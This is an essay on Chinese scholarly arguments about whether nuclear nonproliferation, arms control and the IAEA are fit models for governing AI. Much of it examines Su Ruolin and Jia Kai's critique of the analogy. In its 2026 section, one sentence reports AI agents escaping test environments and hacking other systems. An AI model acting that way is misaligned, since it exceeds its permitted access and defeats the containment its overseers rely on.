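# Chinese scholarly arguments over whether the nuclear nonproliferation analogy fits AI

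## What is being compared, and who in China is comparing it?

Nuclear technology and artificial intelligence (AI) both have civilian and military uses, and both have made governments fear catastrophe. The nuclear analogy is the claim that they are similar enough for lessons from governing one to apply to the other. In 2023 the head of the American company OpenAI, the Secretary-General of the United Nations and a former US secretary of state each named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, as a precedent for governing AI. Chinese scholars of international security and technology policy have been responding to such proposals since then. Some would borrow parts of nuclear experience, while others think the comparison itself misleads policymakers. China is one of the two leading AI powers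 and one of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

### The nuclear bargain and its agency

That treaty, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built and exploded one since. The five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964.

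Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them, receive them or seek help in making them. They also accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The agency uses accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nobody diverts this material to weapons. In return, these states keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties able to help must share equipment, materials and know-how. The five armed states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament.

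These promises are uneven. Inspectors check whether the unarmed states keep theirs, but the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and appoints nobody to verify it. Membership is still nearly universal, at 191 states according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) reported that the spring 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Anyone who proposes the NPT as a model for AI is proposing a division between haves and have-nots as well as inspections.

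The IAEA predates the NPT. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and it was founded in 1957. Its Statute gives it two tasks. The first, which takes up more of the text, is to promote nuclear energy by encouraging research, supplying materials and equipment, spreading scientific information and training experts, with particular regard for poorer regions. The second is to make sure that none of this help serves a military purpose. Under the Statute alone, the agency may apply safeguards only to what it has supplied or arranged, or where states ask for them. The NPT later required every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. People calling for "an IAEA for AI" can easily miss that, without the NPT, the agency would inspect mostly by invitation.

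The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency did not start from an agreed idea of which nuclear activities were safe. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that states had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that most proliferation crises turned on disputes about where it lay. Governments adopted the rules they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof. Her account weakens any argument that contrasts AI with nuclear technology by assuming that the nuclear case was clear-cut.

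### Nonproliferation, arms control and crisis management

People who invoke "the nuclear example" may mean any of three activities. Nonproliferation means preventing a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. Arms control means agreements among those who already have weapons to limit the weapons or their use. Crisis management means keeping an accident, a false alarm or a confrontation from growing into a war.

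Nonproliferation mainly restrains states that lack a weapon, and it works only if the states that have it can control something the others need. Arms control restrains the states that have the weapon, and they must be able to count what they have agreed to limit. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison review a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, a 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range nuclear forces, and later treaties that reduced the number of launchers. They observe that such limits emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing.

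Crisis management requires much less. Washington and Moscow each built security systems to keep their own bombs out of the wrong hands, including electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right codes. Because a lapse by either could harm both, they also told each other about their precautions, which they could do without giving up weapons or admitting inspectors.

The three have also fared differently. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), recounts how the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and Russia later suspended its part in New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons. Interest in preventing accidents has outlasted those treaties. A Chinese arms-control specialist, writing in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability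 engagement with the United States*, reports that many Chinese scholars fear AI will make accidental escalation more likely and agree that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scholars can hold these views and still think there is no hope of nonproliferation working for AI.

Kissinger and Allison's essay shows how easily arms control and nonproliferation are conflated. Its title refers to arms control, but they treat the nonproliferation regime as perhaps the most consequential product of arms control. *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, took their plan to be largely about nonproliferation and objected that the United States would be asking China to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while its October 2022 chip export controls targeted China. China is an insider in nuclear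 matters, but under the chip controls other countries withhold technology from it, so a Chinese reader has reason to ask which role a new regime would assign it.

### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the first of the three proposals before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing records an exchange that anticipates much of the later argument. Senator Dick Durbin asked how an international authority could regulate AI fairly, setting the nuclear examples aside because government had been involved in that field "from day one". Altman replied that there was a precedent, saying "We've done it before with the IAEA." He thought the idea workable because few firms make competitive AI chips and the United States has power over those companies. The United States could set standards that other countries would then need to join.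 When another senator raised China, Altman added that the controls need not come from a world organisation so long as they had global effect. From Beijing's perspective, this is a plan for other countries to sign up to American rules.

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, delivered on 18 July 2023 at the Council's first debate on AI, António Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body. He named three possible inspirations for it: the IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does not carry out inspections. His endorsement of the nuclear model was therefore looser than many later summaries suggest.

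Kissinger and Allison published their essay in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October 2023. They addressed it to the United States and China in particular because they believed only those two countries could then train the most advanced models. They proposed that Presidents Biden and Xi meet, exchange their assessments of the risks and appoint an advisory group of scientists. Formal negotiations and an agency "comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency" would come later. They dismissed calls for a pause in AI development or for control by a global governmental body, which seemed to them to repeat nuclear-era proposals that had failed because leading states would not subordinate their sovereignty.

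This order of events is sometimes reversed. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the trap of the nuclear-technology analogy", 2025), by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, states that Guterres drew on Kissinger and Allison's view, but he spoke almost three months before Kissinger and Allison's essay appeared. The error has little effect on the paper's argument, but it makes the proposals look more like a single campaign than they were.

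Two of the three proposals included reasons to doubt the analogy. Guterres told the Council that powerful models were already in public hands, that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can cross borders leaving very little trace, and that private firms have a role with few parallels in other strategic technologies. Kissinger and Allison likewise named private developers, the digital nature of AI and a pace of change too fast for long negotiations. They thought the differences "at least as significant as the similarities". Altman gave no such list, but Durbin had already raised the point about government with him. Since the proposers already knew of these differences, Chinese critics who raise them need to show that they make borrowing from the nuclear case useless or harmful.

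Scholars elsewhere have faced the same problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover the early control of a new technology, international security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress the limits of that model. Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely alike. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes it possible to discuss bold proposals, and offers warnings. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to cement American dominance.

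Her selection somewhat favours that finding. She left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and works that make no recommendations for AI, which will have excluded some outright critics. She also searched only for texts in English, so her sample misses almost all of the Chinese-language debate.

### Who is writing in China

Most of the scholars in this debate work for public universities or state institutes, which have closer ties to government than a foreign reader might expect. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as main conduits for policy ideas in China and frequent advisers to senior leaders. University presidents are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. That description covers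 Tsinghua and Peking University in Beijing and Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong in Shanghai, the four universities that matter most in this debate.

Tsinghua has the strongest personal ties to government. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, directs its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks in Track 2 dialogues, where non-officials meet to inform their governments. Xue Lan, who leads another Tsinghua institute, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The university is also the hub of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues find the network's claim to government support credible but its exact relationship to the state unclear.

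Su and Jia, both associate professors of international and public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong, published their article in a bimonthly journal run by Peking University's School of International Studies. Fudan, a public university of similar standing, has long been a centre for the study of the United States.

Two other bodies are part of the state. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) answers directly to the State Council and publishes several of the country's leading journals. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a Beijing research institute that analysts abroad generally link to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. A writer may be closer to the government, or further from it, than their employer is. Fu Ying, for example, works at a university, but few people at any institute have spent as many years in the Foreign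 Ministry.

These scholars also differ in training. The specialist writing for Brookings describes two Chinese schools of thought on strategic stability. The first treats nuclear weapons as one of many factors in relations between states and has wide influence among academics and diplomats. The second, made up of technical experts and military scholars, focuses more narrowly on what would tempt a country to strike first or build more weapons. Its members attend the nuclear dialogues but have less academic influence. Someone from the first school will tend to interpret a question about AI and the NPT as one about the whole US-China relationship.

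### What each kind of text shows

A journal article is the best evidence of what a scholar thinks, because it has room for a full argument with sources and concessions. In a typical first-page note, Su and Jia thank anonymous reviewers, acknowledge a grant from the National Social Science Fund and accept sole responsibility for the text, which is some assurance that the argument is their own. But the grant also shows that the state helps decide which subjects get money, and a scholar who doesn't mention official policy in such an article may not agree with it.

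A think-tank report is better evidence of what an institution will publicly endorse. Several people may have drafted it, officials may be among its intended readers, and a report written jointly with foreigners contains wording that both sides could accept. Its recommendations deserve more weight than its theory, and attributing any single sentence to one member of the team is risky.

Newspaper commentaries are the best source for the message an author wants to send, but the weakest evidence of private judgement. In February 2025, Fu Ying announced the new association to foreign readers in an opinion piece in the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language Hong Kong daily. The headline was a call for cooperation on AI safety to rise above geopolitics. Such pieces are short, tied to an occasion and written for a chosen audience. Where a scholar's commentary and journal article disagree,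 the article deserves more weight as evidence of what the scholar believes, though the commentary may still be the better guide to what Beijing would like others to hear.

The Chinese government has traditionally preferred to deal with such questions through the United Nations, according to Singer and colleagues. It set out its outlook in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and weeks later it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2024 the Party leadership made a system for supervising AI safety one of its goals, though economic growth through AI has remained the more immediate priority. The government has since proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

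### Three verdicts

Judgements of the nuclear analogy fall into three categories. The analogy is *workable* if a nuclear institution or rule could do the same job for AI after some adjustment, as Altman supposed the IAEA could. It is *partly useful* if particular practices or warnings carry over but the system as a whole does not. Kissinger and Allison mostly take this view, although their closing call for an agency goes further. The analogy is *misconceived* if it does harm by drawing attention to the wrong dangers or encouraging controls that would hold back a useful technology without making it safer. Su and Jia, who call the analogy a trap, come closest to this view.

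Each verdict applies to a claim rather than a scholar, because the same scholar may find nonproliferation misconceived for AI, arms control partly useful and crisis management workable. Much of the apparent disagreement among Chinese writers arises because they are judging different parts of the nuclear record.

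## Why do some Chinese scholars call the nuclear analogy a trap?

Su and Jia make the fullest Chinese case against the nuclear analogy. They object to the inference that because AI resembles nuclear technology, governments should control it in the same way. They expect strict controls to keep AI from people who could benefit from it and to widen the gap between countries that have the technology and countries that lack it. They also expect such controls to miss the most serious dangers, which arise differently from nuclear ones.

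### Three similarities and a theory of power

The two scholars accept three similarities between nuclear technology and AI, drawn from earlier research. Both are potentially disruptive, since each has civilian and military uses and can shift the balance of power between states. Both carry a risk of catastrophe. Both therefore seem to need urgent governance, and great-power rivalry adds to the urgency because each technology happened to take off as international politics was becoming more confrontational.

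Su and Jia trace this reasoning to the international relations theory of "leading sectors". A leading sector grows out of an innovation that transforms an economy and greatly raises its productivity. According to the theory, a country gains power by mastering such an innovation before its rivals. The usual examples are steam-powered textile-making in Britain and the chemical industry in Germany. Anyone who counts both nuclear technology and AI as leading sectors will expect states to race for both, and may want similar controls to keep the race from becoming reckless.

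They object, drawing on the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding, that diffusion matters as well as invention. A new technology has to spread through the economy before it does much for national power. Electrification took 50 years after it first appeared to speed up growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. A country could have been first with electric power and gained little from it for decades. The two scholars think AI spreads very differently from nuclear technology and more like solar power.

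The 50-year delay is good evidence about economic power but weaker evidence about danger. The atomic bomb changed relations between states in 1945 without raising anyone's productivity. The 2023 proposals likewise rested on fear of harm, not on a theory of growth. A country might need 50 years to get the full economic benefit of AI and still suffer a disastrous misuse of it within a few years. The objection is therefore much stronger against governments that treat AI as a race won by the first inventor than against people who want safety controls.

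### A comparison between two exceptions

Su and Jia explain what they call the "disruptive technology" error by first describing how analogies work. People reach for a familiar case when they are uncertain, partly because it makes them less anxious. Su and Jia draw on structure-mapping theory, which the American psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983, to argue that a sound analogy must match a system of relations, not just surface features. For example, an atom is like the solar system because in both, light bodies circle a heavy one that attracts them, and the sun's heat is irrelevant to the comparison.

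Roughly speaking, nuclear inspection works because a bomb needs scarce material that comes from a limited number of facilities, so inspectors who keep account of the material can notice when some goes missing. For the purpose of inspection, the analogy would be sound if similar conditions held for AI. The two technologies' shared importance is only a surface similarity.

Su and Jia go further and think this may be the most misleading sort of analogy there is, because it exaggerates how far AI differs from other present-day technologies and then looks for common traits in two exceptions from different eras. Most international relations scholars regard nuclear weapons as an outlier, a rare technology that changed world politics almost regardless of how states chose to use it. People now regard AI as an outlier too, but this means only that each technology differs from the others of its own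 time.

They take the point about outliers from the American political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom they also list among the scholars inclined to compare AI with the bomb because of their long work on nuclear questions. But Horowitz co-wrote *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers that reaches much the same verdict as the Chinese article. On the outlier argument, the commentary adds that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so what counts is whether a state has one, while the value of AI rises by degrees with its performance, as it does for aircraft carriers or engines.

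Su and Jia argue that if people see AI as the new bomb, governments will treat it as a matter of national security, and states tend to develop such technologies in secret with few participants. They already see this in disputes over whether OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek should release their models openly. Opponents fear handing key technology to rivals, but Su and Jia value openness because it lets developers everywhere improve the code. They also fear that AI will draw money and talent away from other fields. Research on AI goes back to the 1950s, yet experts broadly agreed on its importance only after late 2022. They will probably not recognise the next important technology in time either, and a country that has concentrated on AI may miss it.

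These are forecasts, and there is little evidence that the analogy is to blame. The nuclear comparisons that the article cites go back to 2016, years before the consensus formed. The technology changed in late 2022, and people who had tried ChatGPT could take it seriously without a comparison to Hiroshima. DeepSeek released its models openly despite the nuclear comparisons. Any great enthusiasm for AI could lead to the neglect of other fields, even among people who compare AI with electricity.

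One of Su and Jia's recommendations is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They say regulators should target the components through which AI spreads, not its final form or function. The IAEA does something similar when it accounts for nuclear material rather than finished bombs, and Su and Jia later describe nuclear governance as control over raw materials and facilities. Their proposal therefore shares the nuclear model's idea of controlling components, though it differs on which components governments can control.

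### The wrong Cold War

The "Cold War" error, as critics describe it, starts from the idea that nuclear technology and AI both advanced quickly while two great powers were competing. People who reason this way take the American-Soviet arms race as evidence of how the United States and China are likely to behave, and the superpowers' joint effort against the spread of nuclear weapons as a model for what the two countries should do.

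Su and Jia answer by contrasting the Cold War with the present. In the Cold War, two blocs with almost no economic ties fought for global supremacy, and each treated the other's gain as its own loss. The world now has several powers, and the United States and China depend on each other for trade, technology and supplies and can both gain from the relationship. Su and Jia think the separation of the blocs also helped nonproliferation, because it made the spread of nuclear technology easier to contain. Talk of a new Cold War might also bring one about. If both governments come to believe that they must "win" in AI, they will find it harder to cooperate and easier to start an arms race.

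Their most original argument concerns countries outside the top two. An AI scheme that resembled the NPT would remind latecomers of how that treaty, with its 1967 cut-off, restricts them. Governments that expected a similar cut-off for AI would have a reason to rush ahead before the rules were settled, which would waste resources and intensify the race. The argument requires only that governments believe a cut-off is coming, whether or not AI resembles uranium.

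The article should have drawn these contrasts more carefully. It cites "existing research" to show that the Cold War comparison is wrong, including Yuen Foong Khong's *The US, China, and the Cold War Analogy* (2019). But Khong, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, argues that the Cold War is the best available precedent for US-China relations. He points to a two-power structure in Asia, a contest of ideologies and mutual nuclear deterrence. He names economic interdependence as the most striking difference but adds that Washington had already begun to reduce it.

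A second citation has a similar problem. The article cites Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen, Chen Qi and colleagues (2023), in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, for the view that the United States and China could borrow from the superpowers' cooperation against proliferation. But the cited passage reports what some arms-control specialists think about restraint between armed rivals, including channels for dialogue, confidence-building measures and common rules. Su and Jia present this arms-control argument as one about nonproliferation, which makes the borrowing look less plausible than it is.

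Interdependence is also a strange reason for rejecting Cold War lessons about cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep the bomb from spreading even though they hardly traded, and the United States and China, as large trading partners, have more to lose by failing to agree about AI. Su and Jia themselves see ample room for cooperation, but they also mention the American chip rule of January 2025, which was meant to cut some of the ties their argument relies on. The argument from many powers is also incomplete, because a world with several great powers can still have two leaders in one technology, and the number of leaders is what matters for an agreement about the most advanced systems. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's computing power for building AI models at more than two-thirds.

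Su and Jia argue that some people don't learn from a historical analogy but choose it to support a policy they already hold. Their example is American hawks, who they say promote the Cold War comparison to mobilise opinion at home and justify a hard line on China. The article cites no evidence for this, and the charge does not fit Kissinger and Allison, who wanted Biden and Xi to talk. Chinese scholars could face the same charge, because chip controls on their country give them a motive to compare AI with electricity rather than uranium. Which comparison is better does not depend on either side's motives.

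### How other Chinese scholars see the rivalry

Beijing regularly objects to American "Cold War thinking", and many Chinese scholars also reject the Cold War label, though for more varied reasons. Yin Jiwu (2020) argues in *The Cold War analogy's misrepresentation of the essence of US–China strategic competition* that historical analogies are "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding the relationship. He says scholars who apply "cold war" to a case it does not fit stretch the concept until it explains little. He recommends a more general concept that covers both the US–Soviet and US–China rivalries, so that scholars can compare them without assuming that one will repeat the other.

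Huang Zhong (2022), of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, attributes the original Cold War to a power vacuum after 1945 in which the United States and the Soviet Union could clash, irreconcilable interests, and ideological hostility that worsened each leadership's view of the other. He judges that none of these conditions holds today and that a two-power world is far from forming. He prefers the term "quasi-cold war", but still thinks US-China relations may deteriorate.

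Others argue that the two countries are competing over different things than the Cold War rivals were. Wu Xinbo (2020), of Fudan University, sees the contest as fundamentally about economic strength and the ability to govern a society well. Jie Dalei (2020), of Peking University, accepts that ideology has become more prominent but calls the competition "defensive", meaning that each side worries about its own order, whereas the Cold War confrontation was "offensive". *The Ideology Trap*, published later in the American journal *International Security*, also finds Cold War analogies misplaced for the ideological part of the rivalry.

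Scholars disagree most sharply about the number of great powers, a premise that Su and Jia treat as settled. Yan Xuetong, dean of Tsinghua's Institute of International Relations, predicted in *Will the World Move Into a New Cold War After the Pandemic?* (2020) that the world would be bipolar again within two decades. He does not infer a new Cold War from this. In *The Uneasy Peace of Sino-U.S. Competition* (2022), he observed that scholars had been forecasting one since Barack Obama's second term and that it had not arrived.

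Some of his colleagues are gloomier. Wang Jisi of Peking University wrote in *The Plot Against China?* (2021) that the contest might prove longer, wider and more intense than the Cold War. The economist Yao Yang, also at Peking University, states in *The New Cold War* (2021) that the Trump administration started a new cold war, and names China's growing challenge to American technological supremacy among the causes. Liu Shengxiang and Chen Feiyu (2022) see strong signs that the rivalry is repeating the American-Soviet pattern, although they think careful management could keep it benign. Because Beijing dislikes the comparison, Chinese scholars who come close to endorsing it deserve some attention.

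According to an interview in China Leadership Monitor, an American journal, the Chinese contributors to a book by American and Chinese scholars also reject the comparison with the Soviet era but accept that security competition will largely define the relationship. For AI, that concession matters more than whether the rivalry is called a Cold War, because arms control requires rivals who fear each other's weapons and want to limit the danger, whether or not they are in a Cold War. Most of these writers describe something like that kind of rivalry.

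### Can a flawed analogy still teach something?

No Chinese scholar appears to have published a reply to the article. The best answers to it come from works on analogy in general and from Americans writing about AI. Their shared objection is that a list of differences defeats an analogy only if the person using it needs the two cases to be alike in those ways.

Khong argues that finding more similarities and differences cannot end the argument, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be decisive. He would use an analogy to make predictions and then check them. His example is the American debate in the 1960s over sending troops to Vietnam. Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought the war would go as Korea had. His deputy George Ball expected it to go as it had for France, which lost at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Ball saw that argument alone would not settle the disagreement and proposed sending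 troops for three months, then withdrawing if they failed.

Khong applied the method to his own comparison. He predicted in 2019 that the US-China rivalry would at first centre on East Asia, intensify through a series of crises and stay short of war. He also listed developments that would count against him, such as the lifting of most sanctions on China after the trade deal of early 2020 or an end to economic decoupling after that year's American election. Washington instead tightened controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. Su and Jia do not say what evidence would change their minds about the nuclear analogy, and their article would be stronger if they did.

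Other writers accept nearly all the differences but keep a few lessons. Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten features unique to AI, and judge the differences more significant. They still recommend two practices from the nuclear record, dialogue between adversaries and the sharing of safety technology such as electronic locks on warheads. Neither depends on scarce materials or separate economies. McFaul (2022), a former US ambassador to Russia, takes the same approach to the Cold War as a whole. He wants analysts to identify successes to copy, mistakes to avoid and problems that need an entirely new strategy.

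The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (2025), which the Chinese article cites as an example of nuclear thinking about AI, makes the even more modest claim that nuclear policy experts already understand problems such as arms races and shrinking time for military decisions. A reader could accept every contrast the Chinese article draws and still agree with this claim.

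Su and Jia acknowledge that defenders of the analogy call it imperfect but useful, and they concede in their conclusion that it has prompted serious thought about AI's risks. They reply that a bad analogy misleads people whatever its users intend. This has some force, since people can extend a limited lesson too far. Kissinger and Allison carefully listed the differences between AI and nuclear weapons and still ended by calling for an agency like the IAEA. But that risk is a reason to state exactly which lesson one is borrowing, not to reject the electronic locks.

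In *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), published in the same issue of the journal, Qi Haotian (2025) sorts international relations over AI by how high the risk is and how easily people can identify it. He finds four patterns: regulation and prevention, joint development, racing and confrontation, and cautious separation. His cases range from military modernisation and the control of strategic nuclear risks to green industry and the energy used by computing. Qi is not responding to the other contributors, but his scheme suggests that whether the nuclear analogy fits may depend on how AI is used. Nuclear experience could help with AI in nuclear command, for example, but be useless for AI in solar-panel factories.

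### Electricity, steam engines and food safety

Su and Jia warn against the nuclear analogy and suggest seven others. They compare AI to the internet and biotechnology because it is decentralised, to aspartame and polyethylene because it is an ingredient of many products, and to the steam engine and electricity because it is generally useful. They credit the electricity comparison to Fu Ying. They also suggest food safety as a model for governing AI, because AI needs a variety of standards.

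They want these comparisons to calm the public. Citing earlier research, they argue that expert warnings have done more than any real disaster to make people worry about AI, and that a frightened public may push its leaders towards a more aggressive foreign policy. They conclude that experts should choose analogies that do not cause panic. This is a very different standard from the match in deep structure that they demanded of the nuclear analogy. They are choosing comparisons for their effect on the public, which they accuse American hawks of doing.

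The seven comparisons vary in how well their structure fits AI. Electricity and steam were exceptional in their own times, so comparing AI with them also pairs outliers from different eras. The same article even describes the steam engine earlier as a textbook leading sector. Electricity does resemble AI in one important way, because its benefits came slowly and through uses in many industries that nobody could have listed beforehand. It is therefore a good guide to economic growth, but it is a poor guide to misuse, since cheaper electricity did not give a beginner an expert's help in making a poison.

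Biotechnology is an odd comparison for anyone who wants to avoid alarm, since Klyman and Piliero recommend it to encourage caution. They want AI companies to assess risks first, as researchers who work with dangerous pathogens must. The comparison with food safety has a different weakness, because food inspectors mostly know which contaminants to look for, whereas Su and Jia insist that neither regulators nor developers can foresee AI's risks.

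They say they offer several comparisons because no single one is adequate. This is reasonable, and Khong lists using several analogies as a standard remedy for the faults of any one. Klyman and Piliero mention researchers at Cambridge who have collected 55 analogies for AI. AI Frontiers adds comparisons to the US Food and Drug Administration and the UN agencies for aviation and telecommunications. But a longer list can still include nuclear technology for the few risks it fits. The article gives good reasons to stop treating it as the main analogy, but no good reason to exclude it.

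### A technology without its missile crisis

Fear during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union possible. Khong recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear conflict at one in three. The shock led the two governments to set up a hotline between their leaders and sign a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. According to Su and Jia, AI has had no such crisis, so people who compare it with the bomb are drawing on alarm that came from a nuclear crisis.

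Two years earlier, Zhu and colleagues had written that new international norms usually follow a huge, urgent crisis that captures the attention of leaders and the public, and that even then the norms take a long time to form. Governments faced less pressure over autonomous weapons because campaigners had no evidence comparable to the casualty figures and photographs of maimed people used in the campaign against landmines. In 2023 the team judged that military AI had not yet caused harm on a global scale.

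Nuclear history supports this only in part. The IAEA, which most of the AI proposals mention, was founded five years before the Cuban crisis, so that crisis cannot explain its creation. Klyman and Piliero instead trace nuclear governance to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that governments will not need a similar catastrophe before they regulate AI. Khong thinks Washington and Beijing have already learned from Cuba that they should agree on ways to manage their rivalry before a similar crisis occurs. On his reading, the absence of such a crisis is a reason to study the nuclear record now.

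The premise became harder to state without qualification in 2026, because real incidents, and not only experts' warnings, now give people cause to worry. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (December 2026) reported a warning that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

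None of this amounts to a Cuban crisis, because no two governments have come to the edge of war over AI. The British agency said that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The damage has fallen on many separate victims, which fits Su and Jia's picture of scattered risk. The diplomatic response has been correspondingly weak. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline within a year of the Cuban crisis, but the United States and China both stayed away when six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

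## Does it matter that AI is a civilian technology built by companies?

Chinese scholars often cite the leading role of companies as a reason to doubt the nuclear analogy. Only states can join the NPT, whereas ten companies signed the Paris Call alongside six governments. These scholars also point to AI's enormous range of civilian uses, although nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses too.

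Both supporters and critics of the analogy point out that AI, like nuclear technology, is dual-use. Supporters conclude that AI needs controls, as nuclear technology did, while critics argue that such controls would burden hospitals, banks and schools. Su and Jia accept the similarity but argue against the analogy partly on the grounds that AI has far more civilian uses.

### From civilian use to military use

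A civilian nuclear programme can lead to a bomb, but only through a few kinds of plant. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent, so a country that wants a uranium bomb needs an enrichment plant. A country can also extract plutonium for a bomb from used reactor fuel, which takes a reprocessing plant. A hospital that treats cancer with radioactive isotopes has neither kind of plant, so governments can share many peaceful uses like this one widely.

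AI has no equivalent of enriching uranium to weapons grade. Software that finds tumours in scans uses much the same methods as software that finds vehicles in drone footage, and a language model can summarise patient records or intelligence reports without modification. Zhu and colleagues add that developers can use openly available components to help train military systems. A government therefore can't tell how much military advantage a rival will gain from its civilian AI industry, and may arm itself out of fear.

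Armed forces still have to adapt civilian AI before they can fight with it. Zhu and colleagues describe an American approval process in which filing the application took two weeks, sharing the necessary data took another six months, and persuading other departments to run the system took six months to a year more. But this delay is mostly paperwork, which foreign inspectors can't monitor the way they can monitor an enrichment plant.

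### Nuclear weapons or nuclear energy?

In the summer of 2026, Chinese party newspapers presented AI's dual use as a choice between nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, a contrast they took from a commentary in *The New York Times*. The commentary argued that the United States treats advanced AI like nuclear weapons, as a destructive power to guard jealously, while China treats it more like nuclear energy, as a less risky technology to share and sell. Global Times' *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), an editorial of 22 July, conceded that the comparison might not be precise but used it to criticise American export controls.

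*People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, followed on 14 August with *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026). In it, Chen Shangwen and Gu Yekai ask whether AI is a tool for monopoly and competition or a public good. They answer that it should benefit everyone, and give as an example Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone may download. Because both articles appeared in the party press, they are good evidence of how the Party wants readers to see Chinese AI, but they don't show what Chinese scholars think of the analogy.

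Nuclear energy is an awkward model for openness because it is one of the most tightly controlled civilian industries. Reactor operators need licences, exporters need permits, and the IAEA applies safeguards. The Chinese text of the Global Times editorial partly acknowledges this, saying that humanity kept nuclear energy by managing its risks through international standards, technology sharing and safety supervision. People's Daily mentions risk assessment and human control of AI but proposes nothing like nuclear inspections. Its account resembles the NPT's promise to share peaceful nuclear technology but omits the safeguards that states without nuclear weapons accepted in return.

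The contrast also treats weapons and energy as separate technologies, though the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either. A country cannot choose to have only peaceful AI. Zhu and colleagues cite research that lists China among six countries increasing spending on military AI and enlisting companies and research institutes to develop it. Su and Jia, who prefer to compare AI with electricity, would have reason to object to both comparisons.

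### What would a ban forbid?

Su and Jia argue that nuclear technology has specific applications, while AI is more a component of many products, services and systems than a finished object. A developer can build the same model into a customer-service robot, a personal assistant or a programming tool, and often cannot predict which use will be valuable. They conclude that nonproliferation is the wrong way to think about controlling AI. They see AI as an "infrastructure" technology and not only a "weapon" technology, so they think comparing it to nuclear weapons draws too much attention to its military uses.

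Su and Jia also distinguish two kinds of ignorance. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where it is, for example which state is hiding material. They call this "information asymmetry", and inspections can reduce it. With AI, they say, the regulator and everyone else face "common ignorance", because nobody can predict what the risks will be or where they will appear. Inspections are of little help with this because inspectors don't know what to look for.

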